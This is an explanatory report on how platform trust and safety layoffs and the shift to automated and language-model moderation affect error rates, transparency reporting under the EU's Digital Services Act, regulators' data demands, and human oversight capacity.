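# Trust and safety layoffs, automated moderation and the loss of human oversight capacity

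## What trust and safety teams do and what automation replaces

Trust and safety is the internet industry's name for the work of protecting users from abuse, fraud and harmful content. Trust and safety teams write a platform's rules, look for and judge possible violations, answer reports of abuse, and build the software for this work. The term dates to at least 1999, and the auction site eBay was an early user (Blackwell, *Content Moderation Futures*, 2025). The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) says more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide.

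Since late 2022, several of the largest platforms have cut trust and safety staff and handed much of their work to automated systems. How much this matters depends on which parts of the work people no longer do. Following a single post is the easiest way to see those parts.

### One post, from upload to police report

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a neighbour's front door with the caption "see you tonight". Another user, who knows the two neighbours have been quarrelling, reports it.

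Software checks photographs when users upload them. The check that takes the least computing is hash matching, in which the platform reduces a file to a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files known to break its rules. TSPA's *Common Automation Models* distinguishes cryptographic hashes from perceptual hashes. Cryptographic hashes change completely if a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. Perceptual hashes stay similar when the image does, so they also find resized copies, but they produce some false matches. Hash matching suits child sexual abuse material because no context makes a known image of it acceptable. It can't assess an image that isn't a copy of one already identified.

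Platforms rely on classifiers to assess new material. These models learn from posts that people have labelled "abusive" or "not abusive", then give each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, that predicts whether it is abusive. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a separate enforcement system uses the prediction to decide on an action, such as deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Thresholds determine which scores lead to which actions. TSPA gives the example of a platform that automatically removes posts scoring above 0.99 and queues those scoring between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. The post with a door and three friendly words might score 0.2, so it would stay up until someone reported it.

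A user's report to Meta may never reach a human reviewer. Software resolves the reports it can analyse and ranks material for reviewers by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. Meta has a fair argument for this, since its reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about trivial or plainly permitted posts, while more harmful material waited.

If the photograph reaches a reviewer, that person is typically a contractor in a lower-wage country who judges hundreds of items a day, spending seconds on each and applying rules that change often, as Blackwell describes. The reviewer's decision settles the case and also becomes training data. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, its reviewers label which rule a post broke, and the company uses those labels to train its models.

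A user whose post is removed can appeal, asking the platform to review its decision. Companies automate appeals and quality checks less often than first decisions. TSPA says this is because appeals and quality checks are meant to catch mistakes from every earlier step, so automating them makes a serious fault more likely to go unnoticed.

A reviewer who takes the caption for a real threat passes it to specialists, who look at the account's other posts and weigh how credible, specific and imminent the threat is. If it meets the company's criteria, they send the police a copy of the post with technical details such as IP addresses and upload times. TSPA's *Law Enforcement Referral* describes how much of this process depends on judgement. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes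 the reports to police, but no law requires a referral for many other harms. Thousands of local call centres run the American 911 service, so finding the right office takes preparation, and companies that make many referrals keep contacts for this purpose.

### What a threshold costs

If the caption was a joke between friends, removing it is a false positive, an action against permitted content, while leaving it up is a false negative if it was a threat. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. It doesn't account for false negatives, so a platform can have high precision and still miss nearly all violations.

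To estimate how much rule-breaking content they miss, platforms measure prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of such content. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that it counts views instead of posts because content does harm by being seen, and a few posts get most of the views. Prevalence is a better guide than the figure companies like to quote, the share of removed content that software found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, that share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges that it does not measure what the company failed to find.

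Reviewers matter even when the software is good, because permitted posts outnumber violations so heavily that a small error rate produces many wrong flags. On a hypothetical platform with 100 million posts a day, 0.1% of them, or 100,000, break the rules. If the classifier flags 90% of the violations and 0.1% of the permitted posts, it produces 90,000 correct flags and 99,900 wrong ones, so more than half of its flags are mistakes.

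Checking all 189,900 daily flags at one minute each takes 3,165 hours, the work of about 530 people reviewing for six hours a day. If the company lays those people off, it can remove everything the classifier flags or raise the threshold so that the classifier flags less. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical higher threshold, at which the classifier finds 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.01% of permitted posts.

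| Arrangement | Violations removed | Violations left up | Permitted posts removed | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check every flag | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 3,165 |
| Software removes every flag | 90,000 | 10,000 | 99,900 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold, no review | 60,000 | 40,000 | 9,990 | 0 |

The first row assumes that human reviewers never err. If they got one case in twenty wrong, they would remove 85,500 violations and 4,995 permitted posts, which is still more violations and fewer permitted posts than the stricter threshold removes. Automatically removing everything flagged would also leave work for people. If one in ten of the wrongly removed posts led to an appeal, about 10,000 appeals would arrive every day, enough to occupy 28 reviewers at a minute each. The other nine in ten wrongly removed posts would stay down.

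Partial cuts have a similar effect. TSPA lists review capacity as one of the constraints companies consider when setting their thresholds. A platform that keeps half of its 530 reviewers can check about 95,000 flags a day, and it must either flag less or let software decide the rest, which changes enforcement even if the written rules stay the same.

Meta's real figures look better than the imaginary classifier's. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. The measure covers Meta's software and reviewers together, as the company's *Precision* makes clear, so it is poor evidence of how the software would perform alone. Meta also put wrongful removals at less than one in every thousand pieces of content produced, which could still mean up to 100 million mistakes in every hundred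 billion posts.

By 2026, using a second, more capable model had become another serious way to replace human reviewers. The arithmetic depends on how often the checker errs, whether the checker is a person or a language model, and somebody has to measure that error rate.

### Who does the work

The 90% and the 0.1% in the example are measurements that become outdated. A classifier gets worse as spammers change their tricks and new slurs appear, so engineers have to keep retraining it. TSPA regards trained moderators as the most reliable source of labels for that retraining. Language models reduce the dependence on moderators but don't end it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes Pinterest's system for estimating prevalence, which samples views every day and uses a language model to label them. The system still needs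 a written policy, a prompt that subject experts have reviewed and a reference set of examples for checking the model.

*I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) points out that most trust and safety professionals are not moderators. The 47 people interviewed for it, most of whom had been managers or directors at some point, had worked in policy, product, investigations, legal and engineering roles. Outsiders usually picture the moderators, or reviewers, and Meta's *Detecting violations* reports more than 15,000 of them. Separating reviewers from two other groups helps in judging the cuts, because losing each group should have different visible effects.

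When reviewers leave, the platform loses their judgements on individual cases, and error counts change immediately, as in the table. The loss of the engineers, policy staff and analysts who build and check the system is less noticeable at first, because the classifier runs the same the day after they leave. The damage will probably come later, when a new kind of abuse appears and nobody retrains the model, or when the error rate drifts and nobody samples decisions to measure it.

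Other staff keep channels open to police, child-protection groups, outside researchers and users in trouble. Shulruff and Menking found that these staff also work with other companies on shared threats such as child abuse material and disinformation, and one interviewee described speaking to both sides of a dispute before deciding it. TSPA recommends formal ties with bodies such as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which helps companies detect terrorist material. Losing these staff may barely affect a platform's totals, but it matters to a police officer or victim whose message goes unanswered.

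Meta's stated plan is for software to take over much of the reviewers' work while people keep the other trust and safety functions. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), the company commits to keeping people in charge of writing policy, training and evaluating the models, making the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, and informing the police where the law requires it.

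Together the three groups give an organisation human oversight capacity, the ability to notice, understand and correct what its automated systems do. This requires people with skill, time, access and authority, as a fault at Twitter in March 2021 shows. The company's software began suspending users, for up to 12 hours, for tweets that contained the word "Memphis". Users noticed, but correcting such a fault also requires staff who pay attention to user reports, an engineer who can find the cause, and someone with the authority to switch the rule off and restore the accounts. TSPA cites the case as a warning that an automated mistake can spread much further than a human reviewer's.

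Headcount is a rough measure of oversight capacity. Five hundred reviewers with a minute for each post and no say over the threshold provide less oversight than one might expect from a team that size. A company could also automate most removals and lose little oversight capacity if it kept enough people to sample the results, hear complaints and change the system. Some automation also benefits staff, because reviewers don't have to look at the images that hash matching removes.

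### The cuts, 2022 to 2026

- **October 2022:** Elon Musk buys Twitter and soon halves its workforce, trust and safety staff included, as Blackwell recounts.
- **2022–2023:** Several technology companies dissolve or sharply reduce their AI ethics and trust and safety teams, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026).
- **January 2025:** Meta ends third-party fact-checking, scales back automated detection and moves safety teams from California to Texas, in Blackwell's summary.
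- **February 2025:** TikTok lays off staff in Singapore and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).
- **March 2026:** Meta sets out its phased move to AI-first enforcement.
- **Spring 2026:** Meta cuts about 8,000 jobs across the company, a tenth of its staff, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).
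- **June 2026:** Meta says that AI does half of its content review, a share due to grow by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.
- **July 2026:** TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs worldwide and plans 300 redundancies in Dublin, the figure in The Irish Times' *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026).
- **August 2026:** TikTok announces the closure of its Nashville office, with 250 jobs, moderation staff among them, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*.
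- **November 2026:** Meta employees tell the Guardian of "skeleton teams" in moderation, in a passage that Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes.

Layoffs usually coincided with other changes. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules and cut back automated detection, so a fall in removals afterwards could come from either change, or from the relocation of staff. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that in Ireland and Spain the platforms turned to AI and moved part of the work elsewhere at the same time. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) attributes the retreat from trust and safety partly to pressure from American conservatives and partly to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to report on their moderation. It argues that the Act turned an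 idealistic profession towards box-ticking. New child-safety laws meanwhile gave the remaining staff more work.

All of this makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. A company that narrows its definition of hate speech will record less of it, even if users see the same posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company has begun using AI to help measure prevalence, and the results are due to enter its next reports, so its measurement method is changing at the same time as its enforcement.

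## What outsiders can measure: transparency reports, regulators' demands and researcher access

Meta's change of method is a clear example of a wider problem, which is that the company that cuts its staff usually also produces the figures that would show the effects. Regulators can order a company to hand over data, researchers can collect and judge posts themselves, and employees sometimes talk to journalists or leak documents. But company figures are by far the most plentiful evidence, and one figure that companies like to publish is nearly useless as a measure of quality.

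### The automated share

The automated share is usually the percentage of removals that software made. Suppose software removes 80 posts in a month and people remove 20, so the share is 80%. The company then lays off reviewers, and those who remain remove only 5. The share rises to 94% (80 of 85) even though the software is no better, and 15 posts that reviewers would have caught stay up.

The share can also fall without the software getting worse. On Instagram in the EU, it fell from 96% to 86% between Meta's second and fourth reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to figures that Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) compiled in *From Reports to Reality*. At least half of that drop came from a change in the mix of removals. Software removes nearly all spam without help, and spam removals fell from 29.6 million to 3.2 million.

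Companies don't apply one definition of automation consistently. In its first DSA report, TikTok said 45% of its removals in September 2023, excluding advertisements, were automated. But Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) found in *The DSA Transparency Database* that TikTok marked 95% of its entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions as automated over a partly overlapping period. Meta attributed 98% of Instagram's removals to software alone in its reports, but listed no fully automated decisions in the database. Meta may have reasoned that no decision is wholly automated because people check the software's general accuracy. That reading is defensible, but it makes the two figures impossible to compare.

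### Removal counts

A fall in total removals does not necessarily mean that layoffs have weakened enforcement. Instagram reported 76.3 million removals in the EU in its first DSA report and 6.8 million in its fourth, but the categories in the first report add up to only 4.9 million. The other 71.4 million have no named category. Many of them may have been spam, because Meta added a line for spam in the second report, where it made up four fifths of the total.

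Hate speech removals stayed at about 1.5 million in each of the first three reports, then halved in the fourth. User notices to Instagram about illegal content also halved, from 322,000 to 164,000. A shorter reporting period would explain both drops just as well as a change in the work of Meta's reviewers.

A falling count may mean that users broke the rules less, that the company relaxed them, or that it missed more violations. A rising count is no easier to interpret. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, removing everything the classifier flagged would more than double removals, and every extra removal would be a mistake.

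### Error rates under the DSA

The DSA requires better figures than these. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must publish, twice a year, how many human moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated tools are in each. The companies chose their own formats until a common template took effect on 1 July 2025. The first reports to use it cover the second half of that year.

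*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined those reports for the eight largest social media platforms. The table gives some of the results. Recall is the share of actual violations a system catches. The last two columns give the number of actions each company said it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, with the first figure taken from its report and the second from the public database. The two numbers should match.

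| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Actions in report | Actions in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 171.8m | 183.9m |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 55.9m | 53.1m |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 19.8m | 0.7m |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 258.7m | 169.2m |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 20.9m | none |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 30.0m | 0.2m |

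Facebook's accuracy of 100% and recall of 52% can both be correct, because accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, and nearly all posts are permitted. On the hypothetical platform, where one post in a thousand breaks the rules, the classifier that catches 90% of violations is 99.89% accurate. Software that never removed anything would be 99.90% accurate. Recall is the relevant figure for anyone worried about missed abuse. If Facebook measured it against all violations on the platform, its software missed nearly half of them.

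The companies evidently didn't measure the same thing, so it would be a mistake to rank platforms by these columns. For every 100 violations that Snapchat's software caught, a precision of 94% implies about 6 wrong removals and a recall of 95% implies about 5 misses. Even if the software never made a correct decision to leave a post up, it would still have been right in 100 cases out of 111, or 90%. Snapchat reported 84%, which can't come from the same set of decisions as its precision and recall. YouTube's recall, taken literally, means that its software misses 998 of every thousand violations, yet YouTube reported 99.96% for advertisements.

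The breakdown by language could be more useful for judging staff cuts, since a company that closes an office may lose most of its reviewers for one language while its overall error rate hardly changes. Only Facebook and Instagram supplied error rates for all 24 official languages. X covered seven and Pinterest covered none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

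Reviewer counts can also mislead. A reviewer who knows three languages can be counted three times. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it, and some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle posts from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators under no language and didn't say what they do. X reported more English-speaking moderators than its total number of moderators. A large fall in one company's count for one language would still be worth investigating, provided the company hadn't changed how it counts.

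### Random samples and successful appeals

A sounder way to measure errors is to pick decisions at random and have skilled people judge them again. A sample of removals gives precision. Finding misses requires a sample of the posts the platform left up, which is much harder. Of 10,000 posts drawn at random from the hypothetical platform, about ten would break the rules, and chance could easily make that four or sixteen. A company would need far more than 10,000 careful judgements to detect a one-third rise in violations. Prevalence estimates, which sample views, have the same problem, but they at least include violations the software missed.

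Both methods depend on whoever does the judging. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the people who estimate a platform's error rate share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are checking, so the same misreading of the rules can affect both. They describe a field in which software decides essentially every case that the law doesn't reserve for people, and human effort has shifted to measuring. If so, cutting measurement staff is more serious than cutting the same number of reviewers would once have been.

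Their proposal is a check that uses records platforms already hold. When a company reverses a removal on appeal, judging the same evidence by the same rules, it concedes a mistake. The number of successful appeals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Let D be the removals in a given period, R the number of those later reversed, and ε the share of reversals that weren't real concessions, such as posts restored out of goodwill. Then

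wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

A company that promised an error rate of at most b has broken its promise if (1 − ε) × R ÷ D exceeds b, where D is the number of removals, R is the number it reversed and ε is the share of reversals that weren't real concessions of error. In the paper's illustration, a company promises an error rate of at most 3%, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, which is 4.7% by its own records. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals weren't real concessions.

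The minimum holds even if people who appeal aren't typical, which is the usual complaint about appeals data. If few users appeal, the minimum is just lower. The check can also give a result before the DSA's six-month appeal window closes. In the example, the company exceeds its limit once 64% of the reversals have come in.

The check can show that a company has failed but not that it has passed, because a company that laid off its appeals staff and let complaints pile up would record fewer reversals and appear to do better. The check also needs a target that the company declared in advance. Agarwal and colleagues note that the DSA requires no such target and doesn't define "accuracy". Their paper is purely theoretical, so nobody outside Meta knows how Meta would fare.

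### The public database

The DSA also requires platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict something in the EU. Each statement gives the type of violation, the restriction and whether software was involved. The Commission has published these statements in the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023. They don't include the posts themselves, so nobody can use them to check whether a decision was right.

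The eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in the first 100 days. Trujillo and colleagues found that the companies filled in the compulsory fields but skipped most of the optional ones. None recorded the language of a post, although the researchers believe that most, if not all, could register or detect it. The oddest data came from X, which described 2 million actions against accounts in 54 days in its own report, 74% of them automated. But in the database it entered 466,000 actions over the full 100 days, marked every one as manual and dated them all to the day the content appeared. Almost all concerned synthetic media, mostly pornographic, which reviewers would struggle to find by hand that quickly.

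A year later, little had changed. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. X still described 99% of its decisions as manual. The platforms gave the catch-all reason "scope of platform service" for 41% of decisions on average, compared with 43% at the start. In one day, TikTok submitted 12,000 statements that recorded posts as moderated before they were published.

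The same study contains what may be the best available test of whether the database can reveal a change in staffing. Platforms had told the Commission that they were taking special measures for the European Parliament elections in June 2024, including dedicated teams. The researchers found no trace of these measures in the data, apart from a burst of late action by LinkedIn against misleading comments. The teams may have done little, or they may have done work that doesn't end in a removal. Either way, if the database doesn't show when platforms add staff, it may not show when they cut staff.

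The new template hasn't fixed the mismatches, as the last two columns of the table show. The database includes none of X's moderation under its own rules, and X submitted nothing on 52 days in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) suspect that separate teams at X prepare its reports and its database entries, because the reports are so much better. They can't tell from the data which source is more accurate, for X or any other platform. Meta's numbers in the two sources agree fairly well, so the database is somewhat useful for tracking Facebook and Instagram over time.

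### Figures that regulators demand

A regulator with legal powers can choose the question, the period and the definitions, and can punish a company that doesn't answer. Australia's eSafety Commissioner used a compulsory notice to obtain staffing figures from X. Companies still do the counting, but they can't leave out unfavorable figures without the regulator noticing.

Meta, TikTok and X tested the limits of this power in Britain in 2026. In February the communications regulator, Ofcom, sent them notices under the Online Safety Act asking how many posts they had removed or made less visible, how many users had seen harmful content, and how many British users had appealed against moderation decisions. The notices covered the period from January 2024 onward, according to *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling* (Koopman, 2026). This would give Ofcom a year of data from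 before Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 and a baseline for TikTok's later cuts, but the data would start too late to capture Twitter's cuts.

Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's data demands in the High Court. X called Ofcom's notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said compliance would cost millions of pounds. Meta objected that Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven of its services without a clearly defined purpose (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the Online Safety Act was working, and that it had already narrowed its request.

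One of TikTok's legal arguments concerned the Act's separate system for transparency reports, which covers less information and couldn't have started before June 2026. The companies argued that Ofcom was using a general power to get around the limits of a specific one. TikTok added that Ofcom had wanted an in-house database since late 2024 and had looked for a justification afterwards.

On 30 October 2026 the court rejected the challenge. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), it reasoned that transparency reports inform the public, whereas the notices gather information for Ofcom's own use, so one power doesn't restrict the other. On TikTok's second point, the court held that a regulator may strongly favour a decision in advance as long as it remains open to changing its mind, and Ofcom had consulted the companies before issuing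 the notices. The judges also found that the companies hadn't shown how much work the notices would add to their existing legal duties. Meta said it was disappointed and TikTok said it was considering the judgment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

The ruling makes Ofcom better informed, but it may do little for anyone else. Ofcom won on the distinction that it isn't primarily seeking to publish the data, and the court thought that publishing it might not even be lawful. *UK online safety regulator defends move* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that earlier, in February 2026, Ofcom defended in court its refusal to disclose details of its meetings with Meta, Google, X and TikTok. Campaigners said the regulator was stretching the law to avoid scrutiny.

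### Researchers and insiders

Researchers can avoid the companies' categories by downloading posts, labeling them by their own definition of abuse and comparing the rate of abuse before and after a change. Their definition stays the same even if the company rewrites its hate speech rules in the meantime.

Researchers using this method see only what is still up when they collect it, so they can't tell whether a platform deleted abuse within seconds or nobody posted any. Keyword searches miss new slang. Most datasets also count posts rather than views, so a platform that limits the reach of hateful posts will score no better than one that recommends them.

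All this depends on access to the posts. For years researchers favoured Twitter's data interface, or API, which let their programs request tweets in bulk for free. Twitter ended free access in early 2023, including for academics, and Reddit severely restricted its API. Trujillo and colleagues attribute the decisions to new management at Twitter and partly to AI developers' unauthorised use of posts as training data. Many research projects stopped. Twitter ended free access within months of its mass layoffs, when continuous measurements would have been most valuable.

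Article 40 of the DSA is meant to restore some access by entitling vetted researchers to data from the largest platforms, on certain conditions. Early applicants met widespread obstacles, and in 2026 Trujillo and colleagues described a persistent imbalance between what platforms know and what academics can find out.

Employees and leaked documents can reveal why a company raised a threshold and whether anyone warned against it, which the figures above cannot. But people who have lost their jobs may be angry, those who remain may be afraid to speak, and neither group necessarily knows much beyond its own team. People who leak documents also choose which ones to release. Testimony is strongest when it includes details that others can check, such as a date, a headcount or the name of a tool that the company switched off. The Meta employees who spoke of "skeleton teams" in November 2026 may well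 be right, but nobody can compare their description with Meta's reports without the number of reviewers before and after, preferably by language.

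## How automated systems compare with human reviewers: the 2020 lockdowns and tests of language models

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent their reviewers home and relied more heavily on software. They did this to protect staff, not because they thought the software was ready, so the episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what reviewers contribute. Both companies published figures for the quarters before and after. Their classifiers were far weaker than today's language models, so the results are a poor guide to what software can do in 2026.

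### The 2020 lockdowns

YouTube normally used classifiers to flag videos and human reviewers to decide whether to remove them. In a typical quarter, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos that broke no rule, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. During the 2020 lockdowns, YouTube had too few reviewers to check every flag, so it chose to let software remove more videos without human review. Removals rose from 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter (2020). Removals more than tripled for suspected violent extremism and for material that might harm children, two areas where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

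Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, as Tubefilter (2020) also reported, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so these rates can't be applied to all removals. But uploaders appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the doubled success rate suggests that the share of wrongful removals also roughly doubled. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can eventually lead to users losing their channels, for videos that no person had reviewed. That gave uploaders less reason to appeal, so the share of wrongful removals may have risen further.

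By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans".

On Facebook and Instagram, the results varied by type of content. The table shows how many pieces of content the two platforms acted on. The first two columns come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and the third from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

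| Content acted on | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3m | 275,000 | 1.3m |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0m | 479,400 | 1.0m |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6m | 9.5m | 12.4m |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6m | 22.5m | 22.1m |

Instagram's actions against self-harm content fell by almost four fifths, and those against child exploitation fell by half. Both recovered in the third quarter, when some reviewers were back and Facebook gave them the most sensitive posts first. Guy Rosen, then the company's head of integrity, explained the fall in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), saying that reviewers judged these posts and also helped improve the software that finds identical and near-identical copies. With fewer reviewers, the platform may therefore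 fail to remove many copies of a post as well as the post itself.

Facebook's own self-harm figure also fell, from 1.7 million to 911,000, but this is weaker evidence because most of the decline came before or just as the reviewers went home. Gizmodo noted that the figure had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019. Meta later revised some of its 2020 self-harm figures for Facebook, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*.

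Hate speech removals more than doubled, which Rosen attributed to better classifiers in English and wider automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. He may be right, but outsiders can't tell how many of the extra removals were mistakes. Facebook often couldn't offer appeals that quarter, and it didn't calculate prevalence for nudity or graphic violence because it prioritized removing content over measuring it. The shortage of reviewers therefore also left the company with fewer ways to check the software.

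The pandemic may also have changed what people posted. The lockdowns tested only the absence of reviewers, and only for a few months. Facebook kept improving its classifiers throughout, so the engineers who build them were evidently still working. The layoffs that began in 2022 often removed engineers and policy staff too.

### Four tests of language models

Automated moderation continued after the lockdowns, as York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, acknowledge in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. It increasingly relies on language models, which can read a written rule and apply it to a post. Four tests from 2025 and 2026 help compare these models with human reviewers.

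In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) at Zefr, a brand-safety company, tested six models on finding videos that advertisers don't want to appear beside. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* includes Pinterest's comparison of several models with its own reviewers. University researchers ran the other two tests. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven models posts from the social network Bluesky. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict the decisions of Reddit moderators, most of whom are volunteers.

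The F1 scores in the table combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for removing and for approving.

| Test | Material and languages | Who supplied the right answers | People | Models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi and colleagues | 1,500 videos in a dozen languages, a third of them in English | Professional reviewers, with a senior colleague checking a sample | F1 0.98 | F1 0.86 to 0.91 | $974 for people, $25 to $459 for models |
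| Pinterest | Posts in two policy areas, languages not given | Policy experts | One trained reviewer is the baseline; a majority of three scores 3.4 and 2.7 points higher | Best single model scores 0.2 and 2.4 points higher | About 95% less per label for models |
| Chou and colleagues | 3,306 text posts in English | Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers | Agree with each other on 83–92% of posts in the rudeness test | Agree with people on 84–91% | Not given; three models fit on one consumer graphics card |
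| Alipour and colleagues | 24,000 cases from 24 communities, languages not given | The last moderator to act | No separate score | Best model: macro-F1 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.51 on those that people disputed | Not given |

Pinterest's test is the most informative about replacing reviewers, because its reference answers came from policy experts rather than from the reviewers themselves. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than a single trained reviewer in both policy areas, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.8 points lower in the first and 4.1 lower in the second. In the first area, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 3.8 points below the reviewer in one configuration and 0.2 above in another that included the complete policy document. How a company sets up a model can evidently matter as much as which model it chooses. A majority vote of three reviewers scored higher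 than every model, though stronger models have come out since.

Gemini did better because it caught more violations, but it also wrongly flagged more permitted posts. In the first policy area, its recall was 4.0 percentage points higher than the reviewer's and its false positive rate was 3.3 points higher. If a model with the same differences replaced the reviewers who check 189,900 flags a day on the hypothetical platform described earlier, it would catch about 3,600 more violations a day and remove about 3,300 more permitted posts. Whether that is an improvement depends on the kind of abuse.

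Zefr's reviewers did much better than its models, but the test favours the reviewers, who wrote the reference labels. A senior colleague checked only a sample of those labels, so a model could lose points for being right where a reviewer was wrong. In one case that the senior colleague caught, a reviewer misclassified a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, and every model classified it correctly. The best model for finding risky videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a recall of 0.98 against the reviewers' 0.97. Its precision was lower, at 0.84 against 0.98, so about 16 of every 100 videos it flagged were fine.

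When judging whether Bluesky posts were rude, models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. In the tests for intolerance and threats, every model except GPT-5 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b missed substantially more of the posts that all the human judges had marked as violations than it did in the rudeness test. Safety filters also affected the scores. In the threat test, Microsoft's cloud service blocked 255 to 324 posts for each of the three models it hosted, and the researchers counted every blocked post as one the model had called a threat.

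### Context, languages and new abuse

The models did worst on Reddit. On cases that human moderators had disputed among themselves, the best model, Llama 70B, did barely better than chance, though the "right" answer in those cases was the decision of whoever acted last. Disputes were relatively common over trolling, harassment and brigading, in which users of one community descend on another. In such cases intent often isn't clear from the words alone. The models saw the comment and a description of the community with its rules, but not the surrounding conversation, which a moderator could read. Missing information may therefore explain part of the gap, and a platform that gave its model the whole thread might get better results.

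Some of the errors in Zefr's test seem to have come from misinterpreting context that the models had. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two also classified a video titled "grass dealer" as drug content, though it was about a lawn-care company.

Levi and colleagues found that models generally did worse outside English, even though the main other languages in their data were Arabic, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and German, which all have many speakers. Chou and colleagues tested only English posts. None of the four tests gives results for less-resourced languages, those with little text for training a model. A platform that closes a small language team because of such tests doesn't know how well a model would moderate that language.

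The tests also did not set out to measure performance on new kinds of abuse. Some earlier evidence is encouraging. Chou and colleagues describe HateGuard, a system that used GPT-4 to detect new forms of hate speech on Twitter. They report that it achieved F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.99 and adapted to new terms faster than existing methods. Somebody may still have to recognise that a new form of abuse exists and decide whether the rules cover it. When Pinterest's model repeatedly labels widely viewed posts as violations, the company has experts decide whether they are a new threat, a gap in the policy or a mistake.

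### The case for automation

Human moderators are slow. More than 80% of the labels that Bluesky's moderators applied came at least a day after the post appeared, by which time most of its audience may have seen it. Pinterest's automated system labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times what its reviewers could manage. Pinterest uses the system only for measurement, which is an underrated benefit of automation. The company measured prevalence monthly or quarterly when people did the labelling. It now does so daily, and a member of staff gets an alert when the weekly figure shifts by more than a set amount. In this case, automation has made the company better able to notice when something goes wrong.

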